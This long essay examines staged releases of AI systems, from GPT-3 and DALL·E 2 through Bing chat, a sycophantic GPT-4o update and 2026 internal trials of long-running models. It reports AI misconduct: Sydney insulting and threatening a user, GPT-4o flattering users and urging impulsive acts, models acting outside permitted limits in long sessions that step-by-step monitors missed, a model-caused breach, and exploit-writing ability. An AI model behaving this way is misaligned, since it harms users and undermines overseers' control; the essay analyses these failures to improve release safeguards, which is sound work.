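In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, a web developer, got GPT-3 to write code for web-page layouts from plain descriptions, such as a button that looks like a watermelon. MIT Technology Review covered this that month in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. The article quoted John Carmack, a well-known games programmer, who called the discovery that GPT-3 could more or less write code "almost accidental" and said it gave him a slight shiver.

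OpenAI had already seen GPT-3 write simple programs from descriptions in its early tests, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The company later trained Codex, a programming model descended from GPT-3, on code it had gathered from 54 million public repositories in May 2020, the month before the beta opened. Deep TabNine had shown in 2019 that programmers would use a language model to complete their code.

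Early users' demand for programming applications surprised OpenAI. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, said these applications had captured people's imaginations most, although OpenAI had not built GPT-3 to be good at coding (TechTalks' *What to expect from OpenAI’s Codex API* (2021)). GPT-3 solved none of the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote as a test. OpenAI responded to users' interest by building Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GitHub built its Copilot assistant on a version of Codex.

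Other users found an ability that nobody seems to have predicted. GPT-3 usually got simple multiplication wrong when asked for the answer outright. In July 2020, people using the API or AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, discovered that it did much better if they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces the technique to these users and explains why it works. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem only about 59% of the time. If spelling out the steps raises its accuracy on each to 99%, it will succeed about 95% of the time.

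OpenAI's paper had reported that GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, and early users overturned that result within weeks. This is good evidence that releasing a model to a small group first can reveal what pre-release tests miss. The users had to be persistent. In the discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one experimenter wrote that finding the right prompts was so hard that they almost quit several times.

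The discovery spread slowly, however. According to Gwern, enthusiasts discussed it widely in 2020, and several academic groups then rediscovered it independently. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the research paper that made the method famous appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He takes this as a sign that nobody can reliably measure a model's abilities before its release. The delay also exposes a weakness in releasing models in small stages, since what early users discover on a forum may not reach the people who decide about the next stage. OpenAI's 2022 account of its lessons covers misuse at length but does not mention the technique.

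### AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. The startup Latitude launched it in late 2019 using GPT-2 and had more than a million players six weeks later, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. When Latitude moved the game to GPT-3, one approved customer could give a large public access to the model, so the number of developers in a beta can badly understate how many people are using it. The game was also the kind of open-ended application that OpenAI considered easy to misuse.

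Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, described what the company found with one customer in an essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He does not name the customer, but the details match AI Dungeon. Players' stories quickly became sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. Sometimes the model started them rather than the players. One analysis classed more than 30% of the conversations as "explicitly lewd".

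Accounts differ on who first noticed the problem. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* credits a new monitoring system, after which OpenAI asked Latitude to take immediate action. Latitude writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it saw players publishing such stories in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI. Players had been using GPT-3 through the game since at least July 2020, so the problem had about half a year to grow.

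Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, told Utah Business that the company had not expected so much pornography. Some commenters on Techdirt's study found this hard to believe, since people have always written sexual stories about heroes and dungeons. OpenAI had not put sexual content on its 2020 list of banned uses either. The pornography surprised both companies, but an experienced moderator of online games would probably have predicted it, and might have found it sooner than the beta did if recruited.

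OpenAI gave Latitude a choice between using OpenAI's strict filters and quickly writing its own. The filter Latitude began testing in April 2021 blocked innocent phrases, such as "eight-year-old laptop". Latitude wrongly banned some players, and its moderators read private stories. Players discovered unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the model, and Latitude then found that OpenAI's base model contained some too. Latitude had therefore punished some players for text the AI had written. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. In August the companies agreed that requests caught by OpenAI's filter would go to Latitude's own models instead.

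After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses. Adler says the company worried less about erotica itself than about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. This attachment was a more important finding than the pornography, and OpenAI knew about it four years before announcing, in October 2025, that verified adults could have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Adler objected that the company had offered little evidence that the risks were gone.

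Because OpenAI hosted its model, it could stop this use there, but it could not stop people from turning to other models. Within days of the new filter, more than 6,000 people had joined the online community of NovelAI, a planned rival that ran on the open model GPT-Neo and had not yet released even a test version.

### Three million images

OpenAI was more cautious with its image generator DALL·E 2 than with GPT-3, which it had sold access to while outside scholars were still studying the model's biases. When a Vox journalist questioned this in 2021, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team replied that the company might do things differently with future models, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In April 2022, OpenAI began a preview of DALL·E 2 without commercial use and published a document on its risks. The document warned of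 explicit content and, as BigDATAwire (2022) reported, of deceptive images and biases that reinforced stereotypes.

OpenAI published its first results on 18 May in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022). Early users had made more than three million images. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images they downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its content policy, and human reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flagged. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million, there would have been at most about 450 confirmed violations, or one per 6,700 images. The true number was probably lower, since people rarely keep every picture they make.

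These figures show that OpenAI's staff could review every flagged image by hand and that the chosen users seldom kept images the detectors recognised as forbidden. They don't measure how often the public would try to make such images. OpenAI had selected people it trusted and asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces, which kept many of the riskiest images out of the count. Its filters also refused forbidden requests, as OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* explains, so blocked attempts left no image to flag. People who kept trying risked suspension, and during the research phase they could make only 50 images a day, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2022), which limited how often anyone could try to get past the filters.

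The figures also depend on what the detectors missed. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of unflagged images. By the rule of three, they would need to check about 20,000 and find no violations to be 95% confident that the rate of missed violations was no higher than the maximum possible rate of confirmed ones. Jang reports no such check.

Even a low violation rate can also produce many violations when usage is high. In September 2022, when OpenAI removed the waitlist, users were making more than two million images a day. At the preview's highest possible violation rate, that would mean about 300 confirmed violations daily. Unvetted new users would probably break the rules more often than preview users had.

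### Bias and the July fix

OpenAI had listed bias in April and had asked early users to report problematic images, so their reports confirmed a known problem. But OpenAI wrote in July that the sensitive and biased images users flagged had also helped it design and evaluate a remedy. When a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system began to produce a more varied group of people. In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

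OpenAI did not publish the proportions behind that figure. Because a proportion cannot exceed 100%, a twelvefold rise means that users had found the original model's images of people diverse at most about 8% of the time.

The remedy changed the system around the model without changing the model's associations. Researchers noticed that DALL·E 2 seemed to be adding words such as "black" and "female" to users' prompts without telling them, according to a New Scientist summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*.

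OpenAI found one unexpected source of bias without help from users. It had removed about 5% of DALL·E 2's training data to keep the model from learning to draw sexual and violent images. To test the filters, it trained two versions of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reported that the filtered version produced less explicit content but was more biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* suggested that the filters had removed more images of women than of men. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, since they had no unfiltered model for comparison.

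The July fix is still the preview's best result. At the pace OpenAI had announced in May, only around ten thousand people would have had access by then. OpenAI made the change before it began inviting a million more on 20 July (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The drawback was that everyone else had to wait a few more weeks.

### What outside researchers found

Early access also let independent researchers publish unflattering results. Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tested the model's common sense with fourteen deliberately difficult prompts and examined ten images for each. For five prompts, at least one image met all the requirements, but no prompt produced ten correct images.

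In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that certain nonsense words worked as prompts. "Apoploe vesrreaitais", for example, seemed to produce birds, and another invented phrase sometimes produced insects. Daras and Dimakis warned that this created a security problem, presumably because a filter that searches for forbidden words will not recognise invented ones.

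Other people with access disputed that the words amounted to a vocabulary, and Daras and Dimakis used cautious language. Even so, the claim is a better example of discovery than the reports of bias, because a company listing risks would be unlikely to think of it. It is much weaker evidence that DALL·E 2 was dangerous. In October 2022, after the waitlist had ended, *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) showed that DALL·E 2 sometimes drew both meanings of an ambiguous noun in the same picture.

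The table compares OpenAI's April warnings with what came out of the preview.

| Issue | In OpenAI's April warnings? | What emerged during the preview | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and racial bias | Yes | Users flagged biased images | Changed how the system handled prompts about people |
| Explicit or otherwise forbidden images | Yes | At most about 450 confirmed violations of all kinds by 18 May | Deactivated accounts and made its filters more accurate |
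| Deceptive images of real people | Yes | OpenAI reported no count | Refused uploads with realistic faces and requests for public figures |
| Nonsense words that work as prompts | No | A disputed finding by outside researchers | Announced no specific change |
| New creative uses | Not a risk | Artists asked for new features | Added Outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its borders |

The warnings had covered every serious harm that the preview confirmed. Users mostly helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, and the unexpected things they found were curiosities or new uses.

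### What appeared once anyone could generate images

In June 2022 many people were also using DALL·E Mini, a much weaker image generator that outsiders had built and opened to everyone. According to headlines collected in the AI Incident Database, its users soon reported racist images and made the surprising discovery that it kept drawing women in saris for no obvious reason. Its crude pictures probably did less harm than a more powerful model's would have. But the faults were specific to that model, so they could show OpenAI only what kind of fault to look for.

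Stable Diffusion brought more serious harms after its weights became public in August 2022. Anyone with a suitable computer could turn off its safety filter, and people trained copies on a few photographs of a particular person to produce sexual images of that person without consent. Others imitated living artists. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, found that his name had become popular in prompts and that imitations of his work were spreading online under his name.

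Both harms had been foreseen. OpenAI's April document had covered explicit and deceptive content. In June, an article now in the AI Incident Database warned that image generators could produce fake nudes and political fakes, and might eventually put illustrators out of work. The open release showed how quickly people would do these things and how many would want to.

DALL·E 2's preview could not have measured the demand for sexual images of real people, because OpenAI had vetted the users, removed the most explicit pictures from the training data and blocked such requests. A preview like this tests a model with its safeguards in place, but users can remove those safeguards once the weights are published. To learn how easily they could do so, a developer would have to give skilled testers the unprotected model and ask them to try, with the consent of anyone whose photographs they used. This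 would have to be done before release, since watching ordinary users do it would mean letting them harm other people.

The small preview showed only part of the problem of imitating artists. Anyone in it could ask for a picture in a particular painter's style, and the Vox article described a sea otter in the manner of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Working illustrators are harmed when huge numbers of people copy the same style, which a preview with a few hundred users could not reproduce. A developer could still have predicted the harm from the ability, or asked illustrators what they feared. OpenAI's first users did include artists, but artists who want to use a tool are a poor sample of those it might replace, and the feedback OpenAI described publicly in September concerned new features.

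In its April document, which the Vox article quotes, OpenAI also warned that even a harmless preview might encourage others to invest in similar technology by showing what was possible. Choosing users carefully could not prevent this. Releasing DALL·E 2 in small stages limited how many people could misuse it, but OpenAI could not control what competitors released, and Stable Diffusion's weights were public before OpenAI had ended its waitlist.

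## Bing chat and a ChatGPT update: warnings that did not stop the rollout

In the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI learned from early users and changed its system before admitting a million more. In later releases, Microsoft and OpenAI each tried a system on a limited number of users first but went ahead without heeding a warning. A user in India complained about Microsoft's chatbot more than two months before the company launched it in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, but OpenAI released it to everyone.

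### Sydney in India

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built Bing chat on its technology, but it had started testing chatbots on the public much earlier. A spokesperson told Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, that the company's trials of the Sydney chatbot in India began with earlier models in late 2020.

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT opened to the public, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they resembled replies that people in the West received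 in February 2023. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quoted another reply from the thread, "I do not learn or change from your feedback."

A second user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied was not sure she understood the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

### The first ten days

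Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and admitted people from a waitlist. A week later, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* described a test with selected people in more than 169 countries but did not say how many people took part. It reported that 71% had given the AI's answers a thumbs up.

Microsoft acknowledged that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone. It suggested that a very long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. Microsoft thought most people would never run into this because it took a lot of prompting. It was considering a tool for restarting a conversation and finer controls over the chatbot's behaviour.

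It also reported that people were chatting with Bing for entertainment and to explore the world in general, a use it "didn't fully envision". A few conversations had lasted two hours.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with Bing chat. The chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. The newspaper put the story on its front page. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", according to Mollman.

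On 17 February, two days after its first-week report, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* described how it also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. Publicity probably influenced Microsoft more than its testers' feedback did. Microsoft knew about the problems with long conversations on 15 February but was still considering optional tools, and it limited everyone only after Roose's story appeared.

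Many testers complained that the limits removed the eccentricities that had made Bing interesting. The limits also prevented long conversations that were harmless. Microsoft raised the limits to six exchanges and 60 messages on 21 February, and kept raising them over the following months. It dropped the waitlist in May.

This gradual loosening was a better staged release than the launch had been. Bing's trouble grew with the length of the conversation, so adding a few exchanges at a time let Microsoft check whether the hostile replies came back before it went further. The waitlist had limited the number of users but not the length of their conversations, and one user could expose the problem in two hours.

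### What a laboratory could have found

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing in the same month: "You have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes him and disagrees, arguing that companies should keep such products in the laboratory until they have fully tested them and made them safe. The Decoder suggested that Microsoft may have been right, because large models may benefit society only if companies develop them together with society.

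Scott's claim is about half true. A tester could have found the hostile replies by talking to the chatbot for two hours, but would have been less likely to guess that ordinary people would want to talk to a search engine for that long. The preview revealed that people used it this way, and the hostile replies came out of those long conversations.

Microsoft had reasons to expect trouble besides the complaint in India. OpenAI had warned it about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for overlooking how easily users provoke chatbots into bad behaviour. Microsoft had prepared, though. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that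 researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the possible harms and built their own tools to measure them.

### How the complaint got lost

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted on 19 February that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some cases in its analysis.

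The complaint went to a general support forum, where the person who answered apparently did not know that Microsoft was testing a chatbot, so she had no reason to pass the complaint on, and perhaps nobody to pass it to. Parakhin's team seems to have taken the lack of complaints in its own data as a sign that nothing was wrong, but this was weak evidence because most users never report a fault.

Microsoft's secrecy made it harder for anyone else to help. Matsakis points out that the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. Outsiders found the old thread less than two weeks after Bing chat became famous. Ben Schmidt, who worked on data visualisation at the company Nomic, drew attention to it on Mastodon and wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried the chatbot in Indonesia as well.

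The 71% approval rate would not have revealed the problem either. The complaints Microsoft listed in the first week included out-of-date sports scores, slow loading and broken links. A thumbs down for an old score counted the same as one for a threat, so the rate could have stayed at 71% even if the chatbot was threatening a few people every day. People also rated single answers, while the fault developed over a whole conversation.

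### Whether the India test skipped a safety review

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 that might have caught the problem. Microsoft has described the board's job as reviewing the most advanced models before they are first released or used in a product. Part of the review was to discover what a model could do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. According to the Times article, as republished by the NZ Herald, Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that month that Microsoft denied releasing the model without proper testing.

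A 2025 book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives a second account. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Microsoft did test GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his board of directors. Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

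Both accounts rely on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, and they may share sources. But they agree on the main point, and Hagey's version is specific, so the test probably did skip the review. That makes the November 2022 complaint more important, because if Microsoft was testing GPT-4 in India that year, the chatbot that insulted the user may have been close to the one Microsoft launched in February, rather than one of the "earlier models" used at the start of the tests. No public evidence shows which model the user was talking to.

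The review might not have found the fault, but it would at least have given somebody outside the Bing team a reason to ask what Indian users were reporting. The dispute also shows a weakness in any rule that requires a review "before release". A company that does not count a test on members of the public as a release can run one before anyone has reviewed the model.

### An update that flattered people

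ChatGPT's main model in the spring of 2025 was GPT-4o. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and it did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored the results over the weekend and knew by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

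The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and encourage them to rely on the chatbot emotionally. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the April update, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself, may have combined to make the model flatter users. One change was to the model's reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could favour agreement, and OpenAI believes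 it helped weaken the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and gave it fresher data.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Its safety tests concentrated on malicious users and on high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. Praising a user's foolish business plan falls outside both categories. OpenAI also compared the old and new versions in an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it.

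The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the update felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update because users in the test had liked it. A week later it called the decision "the wrong call".

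A larger A/B test would not have settled the question, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then judged it partly by approval. The same flattery that was a problem would also improve the model's test results, and adding more users would only have made those results look more certain.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose an A/B test has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are in a personal crisis, and flattery raises approval by two percentage points among the others. Even if all 100 people in crisis switched from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would rise by about 1.9 points. Some of the 100 would probably approve too, because the chatbot was agreeing with them.

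OpenAI staged the update to some extent, but its two days of close monitoring came too late, after a one-day rollout to everyone. If it had paused at 1% of users, only about five million weekly users would have had the new version that weekend. The pause would have reduced the harm only if OpenAI had checked those users' conversations for flattery, because the A/B test had already shown that a small group of users would rate the model well.

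OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of its launch process. The company was less prepared for how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it said was less common a year earlier. But in 2021 its staff had already seen some GPT-3 users become intensely attached to chatbots.

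### What OpenAI promised

In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy, and let more people test updates before release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found this post "relatively thin". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), he welcomed OpenAI's second post and compared it to a good report on a technical outage. The second post's main promises closely match the failures.

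| What went wrong in April | What OpenAI promised in May |
|---|---|
| No launch test measured sycophancy | Add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process |
| Good numbers outweighed the experts' doubts | Block launches over behaviour problems on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good |
| The A/B test measured little beyond approval and usage | Improve A/B tests, and sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback |
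| OpenAI did not announce the update | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence matters most and is the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not say how strong a doubt would have to be to block a launch or who would decide, and the public will rarely learn when the company overrules an expert. Unlike users in an A/B test, alpha testers would know they had a new version and could say how it differed from the old one. But volunteers who enjoy testing chatbots are unlikely to be the people most vulnerable to flattery.

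Some later evidence is promising. By 2026 OpenAI was measuring replies that encourage emotional reliance, and it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. But concern about ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users continued after the rollback. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its actions, prompted by a newspaper article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers.

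### Two launches without stages

In 2016, Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that answered people on Twitter, without a waitlist. Users soon got it to produce racist and sexist messages, including one that called feminism a "cancer", and Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. In November 2022, Meta opened Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, to the public. Matsakis recalls that it generated text such as a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took it down within days.

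| Launch | Who had access when the trouble became public | Time to the first strong response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Anyone on Twitter | Less than 24 hours | Withdrawn |
| Galactica, 2022 | Anyone | Days | Withdrawn |
| Bing chat, 2023 | People admitted from a waitlist | Ten days | Limits on conversation length and daily use |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | All ChatGPT users | Two days after the rollout finished | New instructions, then a rollback |

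Microsoft acted more slowly on the staged release of Bing chat than on the unstaged release of Tay. Al-Sibai, in *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It*, made the same comparison and doubted that Microsoft had learned much from Tay. Microsoft was slower partly because everyone could read Tay's tweets, while Bing's conversations stayed private unless a user published them. Tay was also an experiment that Microsoft could easily abandon, whereas Bing chat was a major product in a race with Google.

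The waitlist still helped by keeping the number of users below what an open launch would have brought and by giving Microsoft three months to adjust the limits before it admitted everyone. Most testers liked the answers, so limiting conversations preserved a service that they would have lost if Microsoft had withdrawn it completely. OpenAI could act quickly in 2025 because it still had the earlier version of GPT-4o and could return everyone to it. It could do this because it hosted the model, whether or not it had run a small trial first.

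Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalysing event, after which Microsoft knew it had to solve such problems to avoid similar mistakes. Microsoft had learned from Tay that users would deliberately provoke a chatbot, but it could not have learned from Tay how a far more fluent model would behave two hours into a private conversation. Small trials are meant to reveal that kind of behaviour. The trial in India apparently revealed some of it, but nobody with the power to delay the launch seems to have noticed.

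### What it takes to act on a warning

Somebody has to read the reports and be able to pass them to the people who decide on the next stage. Microsoft could have done this with little effort by telling its support staff which products it was testing and where to send complaints about them, and by asking an engineer to read a sample of badly rated conversations every week. Sorting the reports by severity would have worked better than counting them. One credible report of a chatbot telling a user that they are powerless and alone deserves an investigation, even if it is the only one in a year.

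The developer also needs a measure that can detect the harm. For Bing chat, that meant examining whole conversations, especially the longest, as well as the ratings of single answers. For flattery, it meant a test that did not depend on whether the user was pleased. OpenAI could have written a few hundred conversations in which a person proposes a reckless plan, then counted how often the old and new versions of GPT-4o endorsed it. This would have taken days and turned the experts' vague unease into a number that OpenAI could weigh against the A/B test.

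A company needs to set its rule for stopping a release before the results come in, as Liang and colleagues proposed. Experts often have doubts, and a company that stopped for every one would release nothing. A doubt could instead trigger a short delay and a specific test, and the company would block the release only if the test confirmed the problem. Delaying the GPT-4o update would have done very little harm, because users would have kept the version they already had. Delaying Bing chat would have hurt Microsoft more, since it was trying to overtake Google, but Microsoft could have launched with the five-exchange limit and loosened it later.

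Whoever applies the rule should not depend on the launch for their own success. The joint safety board was meant to provide some of that independence, but it could not do so for a trial it never reviewed. Stopping is also easier before customers rely on a model. For example, when OpenAI paused access to a long-running model in 2026, only its own staff lost access.

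## Severe risks: internal trials and partner-only models in 2026

OpenAI's pause of its long-running model is the clearest case on record of a developer finding an unexpected failure while few people had access, and then stopping. OpenAI built the model to work on one problem for hours, days or weeks without help. In May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old geometry problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Some staff used the model under monitoring, and in July OpenAI reported that the model had at times acted outside its permitted limits in ways the company's tests had not revealed.

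The tests missed this partly because OpenAI had written them for models that work for shorter periods. Many safety controls also check one action at a time, but over a long task, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained the model to follow them for longer. It also built a monitor that checks the whole session and can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

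Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor, but it published no counts. The test was also fairly easy, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those incidents in mind. The model was then used for several weeks without a serious breach, which is better evidence that the safeguards work. But OpenAI did not give the number of users or sessions, so outsiders cannot work out how rare a breach must now be.

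The small stage did not contain all of the model's results. One of them, a technique for training a small language model in fewer steps, became public on the site of an open contest. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries credited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak probably harmed nobody. But a developer cannot recall a published result, just as it cannot recall published weights, and a model that works on dangerous problems could produce results that matter far more.

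### The same gap at Anthropic

Anthropic had run into a similar problem months earlier with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be unusually strong, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before giving a model to staff widely, to check that it would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, in which the model generally went too far to finish a difficult task. Nearly all involved early versions, some of which Anthropic had also shared with outside pilot users. Anthropic admits that it did not know the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. Its automated audits had not imitated long sessions on networked computers well. Anthropic changed the model's training several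 times in response and added new tests, but wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent."

One rare kind of misbehaviour appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, a developer would need at least 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and a one-day review would be unlikely to provide that many. Staff who use a model all day can, and Anthropic had automated monitoring to search the records. Internal use therefore involves few people, like an ordinary small preview, but many more sessions.

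Staff also treated the model differently than testers did. Because it was reliable, staff gave it more freedom than earlier models and checked on it less often. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice does because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A test of the model's judgment alone would not measure this danger, which depends partly on how much people trust the model.

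OpenAI's tests had not predicted the finding, but by July Anthropic had already published much the same lesson in its 7 April account. OpenAI did not say when its own trial began, so it may have started too early for OpenAI to learn from Anthropic's.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 happened before any release stage, during an evaluation for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Developers often remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do, so an evaluation is one of the riskier times to run a model. The limits and stopping rules appropriate for internal use are therefore appropriate for these tests too.

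### What Anthropic knew before it chose its partners

Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability in its own tests, before outside partners could have reported it. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes results that Anthropic had reported from one of these tests. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the results do not mean that the model could break into an ordinary user's computer that often.

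*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack worried Anthropic most. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, so the ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working alone. Anthropic had warned for some time that models were improving at hacking, so further improvement was not surprising, but the size of the jump probably was.

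Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But in outside testing described in the system card, the model failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured and updated test environment.

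Anthropic restricted the model even though its written safety policy did not require it to. Under that policy, the company judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and the system card states that the decision did not come from the policy's requirements. The restriction supports Anthropic's claim to caution, but no published rule would have stopped a less cautious management from releasing the same model to everyone.

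In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which had to use it for cybersecurity. It offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic also planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, much as OpenAI used the smaller GPT-2 versions to prepare for the larger ones.

### Ten thousand flaws, few patches

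By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's supporting infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Most of the details remained secret, because attackers could use a published flaw against users who had not yet installed a patch.

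Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

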